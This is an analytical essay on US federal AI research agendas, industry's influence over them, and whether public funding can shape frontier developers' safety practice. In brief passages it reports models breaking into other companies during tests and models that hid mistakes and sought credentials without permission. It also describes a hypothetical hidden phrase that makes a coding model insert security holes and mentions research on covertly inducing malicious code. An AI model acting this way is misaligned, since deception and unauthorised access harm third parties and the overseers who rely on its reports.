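# Industry in Federal AI Research Agendas, and Whether Public Funding Can Shape Developers' Safety Practice

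## Who pays for AI research, who builds AI, and what safety practice means

The United States government has funded artificial intelligence (AI) research for decades, mostly at universities and national laboratories, while private companies build the most capable AI systems. Deep learning and reinforcement learning, the techniques behind today's models, came out of federally funded academic laboratories, according to *AI innovation*, a 2026 brief from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. The companies that now train the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier developers, include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. They decide how long to test a model, who can inspect it and when to release it.

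A federal AI research agenda is the set of strategic plans, yearly memos on budget priorities, and calls for proposals in which the government states what AI research it wants to fund. Business Standard reported that President Trump's executive order of September 29, 2026, told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", to the extent the law allows. The newest documents may therefore use an unfamiliar name for AI.

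### Which federal bodies do what

Congress created the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) in 1976 to advise the president on science, and its staff coordinate research priorities across agencies. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) prepares the president's yearly budget request, with OSTP helping to review research budgets, and writes the rules for agency purchasing. The *Supplement to the President's FY 2026 Budget Request* (2026) is the official count of federal AI research funding by the National Science and Technology Council, an interagency body that OSTP manages. It has no spending line for either office.

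Federal agencies award the grants and contracts. The National Science Foundation (NSF) has long been the main federal funder of basic science, much of it at universities. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds risky, long-range projects for the Pentagon and, under its earlier name, ARPA, helped pay for the network that became the internet. The Department of Energy (DOE) runs national laboratories and their supercomputers. It also leads the Genesis Mission, the Trump administration's program for speeding up science with AI. In March 2026, it offered $293 million under that program to teams from laboratories, universities and companies (Liu, 2026, *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Department of Commerce, develops measurement methods and technical standards, which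 are mostly voluntary for companies. Within NIST, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models and deals with their developers. By the Atlantic Council's count, it has carried out more than forty evaluations of frontier models.

The biggest spender is the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the medical research agency. It reported more AI research money than NSF in every year that the National Science and Technology Council's tables cover. This is because the Council includes the AI share of projects whose main purpose is not AI, and NIH has many projects that manage medical data. The sums below, in millions of dollars, add each agency's dedicated AI line to the AI share of its other computing research.

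| Agency | 2024, actual | 2025, estimated | 2026, requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 1,270 | 1,265 | 748 |
| NSF | 825 | 890 | 517 |
| DOE, without its nuclear weapons agency | 408 | 560 | 449 |
| Department of War (the Pentagon), without DARPA | 483 | 531 | 394 |
| DARPA | 322 | 324 | 242 |
| NIST | 52 | 56 | 54 |
| All others | 551 | 566 | 419 |
| Total (entries may not add up because of rounding) | 3,911 | 4,191 | 2,823 |

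### A plan, a request and an appropriation

The 2026 column shows a different kind of figure from the other two columns, and people often confuse the kinds. A plan states goals and commits no money. The main example is the National AI R&D Strategic Plan, which the government issued in 2016 and updated in 2019 and 2023. A budget request is the president's proposal to Congress for a fiscal year, which starts on October 1. An appropriation is the law by which Congress lets an agency spend money.

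Congress can also pass an authorization, which sets a funding level for later years but doesn't provide the money. It did this for NSF, DOE and NIST in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, and the Atlantic Council found that appropriations since then have fallen well short of the authorized levels.

The president's budget request can differ greatly from what Congress appropriates. According to Liu, the president requested $4.0 billion for NSF in fiscal 2027, compared with the roughly $8.8 billion that Congress appropriated in both fiscal 2025 and 2026. The 2026 request also proposed a steep cut. It would have reduced funding for computing research in general, the part of NSF's work covered in the Council's tables, from $1,962 million the year before to $836 million, but Congress kept NSF's overall budget level.

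The one-third cut in federal AI research shown in the table, from $4.2 billion to $2.8 billion, is therefore only proposed. The National Science and Technology Council warns in a footnote that the 2026 numbers may not match final spending. It adds that agencies tend to spend more than the president requested in high-priority fields, because they receive and fund more good research proposals. The most recent enacted figures in its tables are for 2025.

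### Federal money and company money

The Atlantic Council puts federal spending on AI research at about $3.3 billion a year, flat for the past four years and lower than the official figure. The difference most likely comes from scope, since leaving out part of the AI share of medical or data projects produces a smaller total. The choice of figure hardly matters for a comparison with industry.

OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025, about $19 billion of it on research and development, according to Financial Times reporting that Stan (2026) summarized in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*. That is about four and a half times the official federal total for the same year. Anthropic's operating expenses in 2025 were smaller, at $12.65 billion, including $7.33 billion for computing and infrastructure, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026). Its computing costs then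 rose to $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026 alone. The best public estimate of the research part, from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), is that at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and the company's own use of its models.

The largest figures in the press are for capital spending. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion on capital investment in 2026. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026), which uses securities filings and adds Oracle, reports $230.4 billion in a single quarter, more than double the figure a year earlier.

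The ratio of $730 billion in capital spending to $3.3 billion does not measure a research gap, because capital spending includes every building and machine a company buys, including Amazon's warehouses, and many of the new data centers will serve customers. Adding capital spending to the developers' research budgets would also count some chips twice, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computing power to Anthropic, which counts the rent among its own costs. OpenAI's expected "cash burn" of $45 billion for 2026 (CNA, *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026*, 2026) is also a poor guide to research spending, because it is the amount the company pays out beyond what it takes in.

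Even the research figures cover different things. A company's research and development includes training the models that it sells. The federal total includes a good deal of medical and agricultural work with little bearing on frontier models, and it measures the money available to agencies for a fiscal year, which differs somewhat from what researchers spent that year. The true federal total is probably higher by some unknown amount, because the National Science and Technology Council's tables have no line for the National Security Agency or IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm, although both take part in the program that the Council tracks.

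Even a cautious comparison shows a wide gap between federal and industry spending. Anthropic's estimated $5.93 billion covers only six months and excludes research salaries, yet it exceeds what the whole federal government reported for a year. NIST's $56 million is roughly what OpenAI spent on research per day in 2025. University researchers also have far less equipment. The Atlantic Council quotes a Stanford University report in which academics with access to AI chips typically have between one and eight, while industry researchers may have thousands. Any influence federal money has over frontier developers is therefore unlikely to come from the size of the sums.

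### What counts as safety practice

Safety practice means what a developer does to prevent harm. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the risks of AI depend heavily on which safeguards developers install, how they test them, and whether they will hold a model back when something looks wrong. Amodei runs Anthropic, and so has an interest in the idea that a careful company can build AI safely. Events support the narrower point that care in testing matters. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Meta's Muse model broke into another company in August 2026, and that Meta blamed a "misconfiguration" in a cybersecurity test that gave the model access to the internet.

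Promises to be careful are hard to assess. The practices below are things that an outsider with enough access could check.

- Tests before release. The company looks for dangerous abilities and misbehavior before customers get the model, and a bad result can delay the launch. OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after its own researchers voiced safety concerns, KTVU reported.
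- Monitoring during training and use. The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord in September 2026 that commits participating companies to watch for dangerous capabilities, particularly in hacking, biology and chemistry, and for models that enter computer systems without permission.
- Security of model weights. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who copies them has the model. Anthropic has built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, as Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.
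- Published risk reports. The company sets out which dangers it looked for, what it found and why it went ahead. Anyone can check whether such a report exists and whether it came out before or after the model. Checking its contents takes access.
- Outside evaluators. Signatories of the accord agreed to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, although they settled on no common auditor and no single test method, Business Standard noted. Anthropic went further in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, where it announced a plan to embed evaluators with access comparable to that of its own risk teams.
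- Incident reports. OpenAI disclosed six earlier incidents in September 2026, including models that hid mistakes and sought credentials without permission. It did so voluntarily, since no industry-wide disclosure standard exists, according to Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor*. Speed matters as well: Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a test in May, and Google disclosed it in September, after the Wall Street Journal had asked.
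- Staff and computing power for safety work. In November 2026 Anthropic said that it was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks.

Figures on computing power would be the most useful, but few are available. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that safety work took about 6% of its AI research computing during one week in July. Scripps News gave a range of 6% to 12%, but it probably combined two separate figures, because Anthropic's 12% was the share for research that AI systems lead. If 6% held for the whole first half of the year and applied to the full $5.93 billion, safety work used some $350 million of computing in six months. Neither assumption is certain, but the result is about six times what NIST reported for all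 its AI research in a year, which suggests that a company could match a federal program by diverting a small share of its computing.

Most of the evidence in the list comes from the companies themselves, which limits anyone who tries to grade them. In July 2026, seven researchers and governance experts scored nine developers for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk, using public data and the companies' own survey answers. Anthropic came first with a C+, and no company got an A in any of six categories, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the survey, so a low grade may partly reflect missing answers. The White House accord does not solve this problem because no law requires a company to follow it, although Trump called it "morally binding".

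### Four terms from economics

Arguments about public money and company behavior rely on a few economic terms.

A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to keep anyone from using. A street lamp lights the road for everyone, whether or not they helped pay for it, so each neighbor is tempted to let the others pay. A published method for catching a model that hides its mistakes is similar, because rival developers can use it for free.

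An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone who had no part in the decision. If a man burns leaves in his yard to save a trip to the dump, his neighbor gets the smoke. Similarly, when a model under test breaks into a stranger's computers, the harm to the stranger is an externality of the developer's test. Company law partly addresses this problem. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and it states in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against those of people its conduct affects, though its own directors do the balancing.

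Additionality is the part of an outcome that would not have happened without the public action. Suppose a city gives bicycle vouchers to 100 residents, 80 of whom were about to buy a bicycle anyway. Only 20 of the 100 bicycles the city paid for are additional. Similarly, if a federal agency had offered to pay for Anthropic's transfer of 100 employees to safety work, which the company was going to make anyway, the additionality would have been close to zero.

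Crowding out happens when public money replaces private spending that would otherwise have happened. For example, if a town starts to fund the local food bank and the regular donors stop giving, the food bank ends up with about as much money as before. Crowding in happens when public money attracts new private spending, as when the town offers to match every donation and people who had never given begin to.

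The National Science and Technology Council describes federal AI research as work that "intentionally complements industry investments", which could mean working with companies or keeping to subjects they neglect. Should officials who write research agendas deal with industry at all? If they do, can a few billion dollars a year change what companies with far larger budgets do about safety?

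## How federal AI research agendas are written and how companies influence them

Companies already take part in almost every step of setting and carrying out federal AI research agendas. They comment before a plan is written, lobby over the budget that follows, and help pay for some of the projects, but only the government drafts the plan. It is much harder to establish whether this involvement changes what the government funds.

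### From a request for comments to an award

The current round began on April 29, 2025, when the National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of a 2025 National Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked the public how to rewrite the 2023 National AI R&D Strategic Plan. The foundation issued the request on behalf of OSTP and NITRD, the program that coordinates federal computing research. It invited researchers, industry leaders and other stakeholders to respond within thirty days, in no more than ten pages.

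Each respondent had to agree that the government could reuse the text without attribution, so a plan can include a sentence from a company's letter without citing it. Readers could trace the sentence only by comparing the plan with the letters. The letters are public, and NITRD's *Comments received in Response To Request for Information* contains 333 of them. Drafters can also use the comments submitted for the AI Action Plan, a White House policy paper of July 2025, which numbered more than 10,000 according to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026).

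The previous round was much smaller. A request in February 2022 drew a little over 60 responses, and the National Science and Technology Council published its *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) fifteen months later. The Council described the respondents as researchers, research organizations, professional societies, civil society groups and individuals. The list does not mention companies, though "research organizations" may include a few.

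Companies have no formal part in the next stage, drafting. The 2023 plan lists 27 writers, all under federal agencies or offices, and ten of them worked at NIST. An interagency working group coordinates the research itself across 32 agencies, by NITRD's count, with co-chairs from DOE, NASA, NSF and NIST. OSTP, the White House office in charge, is small, with a budget of $8 million a year and about 33 staff positions of its own, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). An office of that size has to get much of its knowledge of frontier AI from elsewhere, and the companies have most of that knowledge.

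A finished plan commits no money, so the yearly priorities memo matters more for budgets. The directors of OSTP and OMB, currently Michael Kratsios and Russell Vought, sign it, and agencies are supposed to follow it when they prepare their next budget requests. *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation* (Kratsios and Vought, 2026) set the priorities for fiscal 2028, which starts in October 2027. It also required agencies with research budgets of $3 billion or more to explain within 90 days, by October 19, 2026, how they would change the way they run their programs.

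The requests then go to Congress, and companies can lobby both while the requests are being written and while Congress considers them. Axios' *AI+ Government* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI each spent more on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026 than in any previous quarter, with Anthropic at $1.6 million. At that pace Anthropic would spend $6.4 million in a year, not far short of OSTP's whole budget. These totals are weak evidence of influence on research agendas, because the companies also lobby on state AI laws, chips and much else, and the spending isn't broken down by subject.

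Agency staff turn priorities into calls for proposals. Companies can then apply for the funding, as they could for the $293 million that DOE offered under the Genesis Mission. They can also contribute their own money to projects the government funds. The House Science Committee reported that NSF put $75 million into a project at the Allen Institute for AI to build open models for science, and that the chip company NVIDIA put in $77 million.

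Kratsios and Vought want companies involved earlier, when agencies choose research subjects. They told agencies to keep "gap maps" of unmet scientific needs in collaboration with industry, universities and philanthropy, and to use them in deciding what to fund. They also want agencies to find good projects through the networks of outside funders, and to recruit engineers and entrepreneurs as program officers for limited terms. A program officer decides, within limits, what a call for proposals is about. A company that helps make a gap map or lends an employee as a program officer therefore has more say over the subject than one that sends OSTP a ten-page letter. Kratsios and Vought also told agencies to enforce their conflict-of-interest rules strictly.

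Outside scientists usually review proposals before agencies make awards, but that may change. Kratsios and Vought suggested that agencies try "golden tickets", which let one reviewer back a proposal that a panel would reject. OMB has also proposed that senior political appointees review every proposal before an agency decides, according to the Atlantic Council's *How will Trump’s new science strategy change US research?*. Either change would give fewer people more say over awards. That could help a company with good access to them influence awards, or help a president overrule the companies.

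### Industry's part in each document

The stated role of industry has grown with almost every document, while research on AI safety has come and gone.

| Document | Industry's role | Safety-related research |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 plan | Invests too little in public goods, so the government should | One of seven strategies |
| 2019 plan | Partner, under a new strategy on public-private partnerships | One of eight strategies |
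| 2023 plan | Partner, with civil society groups added | One of nine strategies |
| April 2025 request | Pursues near-term returns and leaves gaps; also a possible partner | Standards, security and reliability, among a dozen examples |
| July 2025 AI Action Plan | Leads innovation; supplies computing and models to researchers | Interpretability, control, robustness and evaluation |
| September 2025 memo, for fiscal 2027 | "Increasingly central", in applied research too | Interpretability, controllability, robustness and evaluation |
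| July 2026 memo, for fiscal 2028 | Co-funder, and a partner in finding gaps | None among the AI priorities |

The 2016 plan uses the public-goods argument for government funding, and no administration has dropped it since. Officials repeated it almost unchanged in an April 2025 notice, which requested ideas in areas that "industry is unlikely to address". They also requested new ways to work with industry. Federal policy has included both ideas since 2019, when the first Trump administration added the partnership strategy.

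In the 2023 plan, the Council wanted partnerships in which companies would share data and models, but it warned that requiring them to release trained models would probably make them withdraw, since the models earn money and give them an edge over competitors. Officials anticipated what industry would refuse and wrote the plan around it, so companies didn't have to lobby. This kind of influence leaves hardly any trace in comments or lobbying reports, and it may well be the most common kind.

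The Council also left regulation to other documents. The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, criticized the plan.

The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), available in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, changed the tone by starting from the aim of letting "private-sector-led innovation" flourish. Yet it also contains the clearest federal commitment to safety research of the past two years. The White House wanted breakthroughs in interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control (keeping a model under human direction) and robustness (withstanding attack). It proposed a DARPA program on these subjects, with CAISI and NSF as partners, and promised to make them a priority in the next strategic plan. The stated reason was that military commanders can't rely on a system whose behavior they can't predict.

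The September 2025 memo *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Administration Research and Development Budget Priorities* (Vought and Kratsios, 2025) kept most of this. It lists interpretability, controllability and adversarial robustness among the areas of emphasis for fundamental AI research, and better evaluation methods among the additional priorities.

Ten months later the same two officials left all of it out of the fiscal 2028 memo. Its AI section has four priorities: AI as an instrument of discovery, models trained for particular sciences, scientific data, and automated laboratories. These concern what AI can do for fields like physics or biology, and none concerns whether an AI system is safe.

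Agencies can still fund interpretability despite the omission. The earlier memo covers fiscal 2027, and the new memo favors basic computer science, which can include interpretability. Budget requests also sometimes run counter to the omission. For fiscal 2027, the president asked Congress to raise CAISI's budget by $16 million, to $27 million, while cutting NSF's by more than half. Still, a program manager defending a safety program in the fiscal 2028 budget can no longer quote the sentence that would have helped most.

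Nothing in the sequence of documents suggests that companies caused the change. Frontier developers have reasons to like public interpretability research, which they could use for free. A simpler explanation is that the Genesis Mission, which began in November 2025 between the two memos, came to dominate the AI section.

### Avoiding industry's ground while asking for its money

Kratsios and Vought gave agencies two instructions that are in tension. Given the scale of private investment in AI, they told agencies to favor work that industry is "unlikely to pursue on its own", and said the Genesis Mission should avoid fields of AI research where private capital is already abundant. But they also told agencies to integrate companies more fully into federal research and to give priority to projects in which a non-federal funder, such as a company, philanthropy, state or foreign partner, pays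 a meaningful share.

In principle, an agency can fund research that companies won't do alone and still get them to share the cost. For example, no manufacturer will build a large shared dataset on materials by itself, because its rivals would benefit as much as it would, but each might pay a tenth of the cost if the government paid half. Kratsios and Vought seem to have such cases in mind when they ask for "pre-competitive" research, meaning work that rivals can share before they compete on products.

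They also vary the rule with the stage of the work. In manufacturing research, they expect cost share for later-stage projects where appropriate, but apply the terms of basic research to early science. Any agency that wants to expand late-stage development significantly must explain why the work would not happen without federal support, a test of additionality.

The instructions about neglected work and cost share can conflict when an agency ranks proposals. Suppose it can afford only one of two. A university team wants to develop and publish a method for catching models that hide their mistakes, but no company will contribute because its competitors would get the method too. A battery team wants to use AI to find a better electrolyte, and a manufacturer offers to pay half. The instruction about neglected work favors the university team, and the one about cost share favors the battery team.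 Kratsios and Vought value cost share partly because it signals "market validation", which work that industry neglects tends, almost by definition, to lack.

The large match may also hide how little the public money adds, if the manufacturer would have paid for the whole project anyway. So the aims do conflict, most sharply for the research that matters most here, which is safety methods that work best when everyone has them. Developers might still help pay for such methods if they expect to use them, but ranking projects by outside money will, on the whole, lower the priority of published safety research.

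The rule's effect is uncertain. Trisha Ray, an expert consulted by the Atlantic Council, wrote that the new documents require grant recipients to share costs, but the memo only directs agencies to prioritize cost share where they can do so "within existing resources".

The often-quoted ratio of three private dollars for each federal dollar applies only to prizes, in which the government pays for a result and competitors fund their own attempts. The Council noted in 2023 that prizes make up a tiny fraction of federal research spending and that winners have often struggled to turn a result into a usable product.

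Ordinary partnerships fall far short of that ratio. NVIDIA's contribution to the Allen Institute project is about one private dollar per federal dollar. NSF's $400 million network of remotely operated laboratories has $380 million from NSF and a little over $20 million from philanthropies, according to the Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026). That is about five cents of private money per federal dollar.

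### The missing strategic plan

The rewritten strategic plan has apparently not come out. In late October 2026, the working group's page, by then named "Super Intelligence", listed the April 2025 request as its newest item on the subject. House Science Committee staff also mentioned only the request in their January 2026 briefing on the AI Action Plan. The White House could have published a plan without updating that page, so this is good evidence but not proof. Nineteen months have passed since the request, while the 2023 update took fifteen months from start to finish.

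The delay fits a wider pattern. The Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, checked the status of all 103 recommendations in the AI Action Plan as of August 27, 2026. It counted seven as complete, 54 as partly done and nine as in progress, and could not verify the other 33 from public records. It found that agencies did best on recommendations they could meet by publishing a document. A research plan is such a document, so its absence is a little odd.

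In the meantime, officials have used other texts in its place. When National Science Foundation staff explained their fiscal 2026 budget request for AI, they cited the April 2025 request for comments, which had included research infrastructure in a list of examples. The National Science and Technology Council tied its summary of the 2026 budget request to the AI Action Plan.

The lack of a published plan matters for safety research in particular. The White House had promised to make interpretability, control and robustness a priority "as part of the forthcoming" strategic plan. Without the plan, that priority rested on the Action Plan and one yearly memo, and the next memo dropped it. ITIF observed in its *Comments to OSTP and NITRD on Development of a National Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that every version of the plan has reflected the priorities of the administration that issued it.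 A published plan would not have been permanent either, but it would have given agencies and researchers a document to cite for three to five years, the period officials had in mind when they asked for comments.

### What companies asked for, and what they got

Most of the companies' published requests in 2025 concerned the AI Action Plan, and few dealt with research. In its March recommendations to OSTP, Anthropic asked the government to strengthen its ability to test models for national security risks, tighten export controls on chips, and ensure that the country added 50 gigawatts of power for AI by 2027. It also proposed improving economic data, such as the Census Bureau's surveys, to track AI's economic effects.

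Much of this has a counterpart in the White House's July plan. The White House gave CAISI the lead in evaluating the national security risks of frontier models, called for stricter enforcement of chip controls, and eased permits for data centers. It also told the Census Bureau and other statistical agencies to study AI's effects on work using data they already collect, such as a Census survey of businesses.

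Google's comments, from the same month, bear more directly on research. The company asked for sustained, long-term federal investment in basic research, the release of government datasets useful for training AI, and wider access to computing and models for scientists. The plan included the datasets and the access, but the president's fiscal 2026 request would have cut federal AI research by a third. If companies had strong influence over the agenda, it should show in the funding, yet there the administration went against one of the richest companies.

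The think tank ITIF, whose supporters include technology companies, wanted officials to make "unlocking AI" the guiding goal of federal research and to favor work that links a system's design to its performance in use. The White House likewise named slow adoption as the main obstacle to getting value from AI.

The companies probably deserve less credit for these matches than the list suggests. The government had been testing models since the Biden administration set up CAISI's predecessor in 2023. NSF launched the National AI Research Resource, a pilot program that lends computing and data to researchers, in 2024, and Congress had ordered a study of the idea in a 2020 law. Officials could have written both items without reading a letter from Google. A widely held idea will appear in many comments and then in the plan, so a match alone doesn't show that a company influenced the plan.

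Better evidence of company influence would be a priority that was absent from earlier documents, that only companies had asked for, and that appeared soon after they asked. Such a case is hard to trace because comments may be reused without attribution and because the strategic plan, where researchers would look for it, is missing.

### Influence through computing, money and people

Companies can also shape research without asking for anything, because they own resources that researchers need. The standard measurement comes from *The growing influence of industry in AI research*, a 2023 *Science* article by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson. They found that industry built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. The share of new AI PhDs who took jobs in industry rose from about 21% in 2004 to about 70% in 2020.

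These figures are dated, but the trend has continued. Stanford University's 2025 AI Index attributed nearly 90% of the notable models of 2024 to industry. Kratsios and Vought note that industry's share of all US research funding has also doubled in half a century, and they cite this as a reason to involve companies more.

This evidence shows who has the machines and the people, but not whether that changes the direction of research. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Joel Klinger, Juan Mateos-Garcia and Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos, 2020) came closer to answering that question by comparing the subjects of papers. Papers with company researchers covered a narrower range of subjects and had more influence than papers from universities alone. Company researchers concentrated on deep learning methods that need a lot of data and computing, and worked less on other methods and on the social and ethical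 consequences of AI.

That is evidence about at least the companies' own priorities. It can't show that companies led university researchers to share those priorities, since they may have turned to deep learning simply because it worked. The evidence also predates ChatGPT and the safety teams that developers have built since, so the finding on ethics may not hold today.

Company funding of professors raises a related concern. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, 2021) examined the funding of computer science faculty at four leading universities. Among the AI researchers whose funding it could trace, more than half had received money from large technology companies. The paper compares this with the tobacco industry's support for friendly scientists.

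The comparison is useful mainly because the tobacco evidence is much stronger. In 1998, Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 review articles on passive smoking. Of the 31 whose authors had ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75. Part of that gap could exist because the industry picked people who already agreed with it, but the gap still connects money with conclusions. Abdalla and Abdalla counted who took money but did not test whether those people reached different conclusions from their colleagues.

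Federal programs now also give researchers access to company resources. According to the Wilson Center, the National AI Research Resource has supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students, with help from 13 federal agencies and 28 private contributors. The White House wants leading technology companies to contribute more of their computing, models, data and software to the program.

Company contributions help scientists who have eight AI chips or fewer, but each company decides what to contribute. The AI Action Plan notes that rigorous academic experiments often depend on access to a model's weights and training data. A company that donates time on a closed model provides neither, so researchers can measure the model's behavior but can't examine its internals. Interpretability research on the strongest models then stays with the companies that own them, although nobody decided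 that it should.

The largest example so far came in October 2026, when eleven companies pledged computing and tools to the Genesis Mission at a White House summit on science. Progreso Hispano News' *EE.UU. lanza ambiciosa iniciativa para una nueva era dorada de la ciencia* (2026) put the value of the pledges at $2.4 billion in computing capacity and advanced models. Fifteen federal agencies support the program with $5 billion, so the pledges equal about 48 cents for each federal dollar.

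In-kind contributions are also hard to value. Computing time that a company would sell for a million dollars costs the company less than that to provide, and almost nothing if the machines would otherwise be idle.

That $2.4 billion is more than half of what the whole federal government reported for AI research in 2025, but OpenAI alone spent as much on research and development in under seven weeks of that year. The government's need for such help is likely to grow. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that, on the day in July when the administration's $5 billion for AI in science made the news, Kratsios told Congress that overall federal research funding was set to fall in 2027.

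The government made the Genesis Mission a priority before the companies made their pledges, which is evidence against the idea that they bought that priority. President Trump launched the mission in November 2025, almost a year before the pledges, and by July 2026 Kratsios and Vought had made it a central priority for every research agency. DOE's national laboratories had partnerships with leading AI developers by January 2026, though, and some companies may have had a say in the mission's design.

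The pledges may matter more for what happens next. Scientists who build their data and methods around one company's models will find it hard to switch, and an agency whose flagship program runs on donated computing has a reason to avoid quarrels with the donors. Nobody has yet shown either effect in the Genesis Mission, and the pledges are two months old. They also give the government computing and models but include no promise about how the donors test their own systems.

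## The argument that a research strategy without industry leaves accountability gaps

In its 2023 plan, the National Science and Technology Council treated companies mainly as research partners and left regulation to other documents. About a week after the plan's release, Sarah Myers West (2023) argued in *The White House AI R&D Strategy Offers a Good Start* that the Council had largely missed the role of industry concentration, the control of AI by a few large companies. West was then managing director of the AI Now Institute and had earlier been an AI adviser to the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection and competition law.

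She praised the plan's attention to who benefits from AI, the environmental impact of large models, and workers. But she objected that the government proposed to spend public money on AI research while saying little about the companies that hold most of what such research needs.

### West's argument in steps

West wrote a short commentary, and some links in her reasoning are only implied. With those links filled in, the argument runs like this:

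1. A few companies control the resources that AI research needs, and they influence academics through research funding and joint appointments.
2. The Council dealt with this mainly as a shortage of computing power among academics.
3. Wider access to computing, without attention to the companies' dominance, could deepen their hold on research, which West calls "industry capture".
4. Companies put AI systems into wide commercial use without adequate testing.
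5. They do so partly because they face too little liability when the systems fail.
6. A research plan doesn't change that liability.

On this argument, a research strategy without industry leaves companies able to cause harm without answering for it, unless the government also enforces existing law, strengthens accountability rules, and directs its research money toward the public interest.

West never uses the phrase "accountability gap", and she doesn't state the sixth premise, though her conclusion needs it.

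 The Council didn't leave companies out as partners, only as something for the government to examine.

### How well the premises hold

The companies' control of resources is the best-supported part of the argument. They build most of the notable models, and Tech Brew (2025) quotes Stanford authors who say that no university can build a frontier system to match industry's. The claim that this concentration weakens accountability needs more support. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now 2025 Landscape Report* (2025) argues that the public can't meaningfully hold firms such as Microsoft and Google to account unless it contends with their power.

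A regulator can watch five companies more easily than five hundred, and small developers may test less, although size does give a company lobbyists, lawyers and control over what outsiders learn. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit with nearly 130 partners from industry, universities and civil society, points out in its *Response to Request for Information* on the 2025 plan that start-ups don't always have the means to run robust assessments. West ends her commentary by quoting an executive order that favors competition among small and large firms, but more competition could mean less testing, at least without rules that apply to everyone.

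West's reading of the 2023 plan is mostly fair. The National Science and Technology Council did warn that the concentration of resources in large technology companies and wealthy universities could skew research, and it proposed providing access to more computing and data through the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). But it proposed no remedy for companies' influence over what academics study, and it counted some of that influence as a benefit because partnerships bring industry's problems to university researchers.

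The claim that more computing could deepen capture predates the plan. Meredith Whittaker, who co-founded AI Now, compared the companies' influence over academic AI with the US military's influence over science during the Cold War, in an essay that Biometric Update summarized. In October 2021, AI Now and another research group, Data & Society, asked the government to pause its work on NAIRR. According to FedScoop's *Researchers argue National AI Research Resource will entrench Big Tech*, they expected the government to license the infrastructure from the technology giants. Whittaker called this "a large subsidy going directly to Big Tech".

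The subsidy has been small so far. Tech Brew put NSF's planned spending on an operations center at $35 million a year, which is tiny next to the companies' own budgets. Some of the work also examines AI systems critically. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes a team at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette that tested whether attackers could make AI coding assistants insert malicious code while their output looked normal. A project at Northeastern University lets researchers study the internal computations of large language models.

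NSF picked these projects to show the program at its best, and the Northeastern team also uses a university computing center. The projects are good evidence that public support can pay for outside scrutiny, but poor evidence on whether researchers who depend on a company's machines avoid subjects the company would dislike. Testing that would require comparing the subjects NAIRR users chose with those chosen by similar researchers who got no help. West cites a Georgetown survey that found data and expertise to be key bottlenecks, which supports the weaker claim that computing alone won't put academics on a level with industry.

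West gave no examples on testing, but other organizations support her. The Council acknowledged that the public often has no way to evaluate privately developed systems, and that some tests of large models are uneconomical for any one institution. According to the Partnership on AI, companies are often under "immense pressure from their shareholders" to launch quickly and have too little economic incentive to check their systems comprehensively.

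Companies do sometimes stop, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. There is no agreed measure of "adequate" testing, so nobody can say how often companies fall short. Liability depends on the harm and the law in question, and it helps to separate the ways a company can escape responsibility.

### Information, obligation and enforcement

An information gap exists when outsiders can't see what a company did. An obligation gap exists when they can see it, but the company had no duty to act differently. An enforcement gap exists when the company broke a duty and no one enforces it.

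Suppose a large developer is about to release a coding assistant. Its testers have found that a phrase hidden in a shared file makes the model write code with a security hole about once in 200 attempts. A fix would take two months and a rival is about to launch, so managers release on schedule. Six weeks later, thieves use one of these holes to steal a small clinic's patient records.

The clinic's first problem is that it doesn't know the model caused the hole, let alone that the developer knew about the flaw. Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (Stanford HAI, 2025) told the White House that a lack of reliable information about AI systems is a central obstacle to governing them. It recommended transparency requirements, reporting of harmful incidents, and legal protection for outsiders who test models in good faith.

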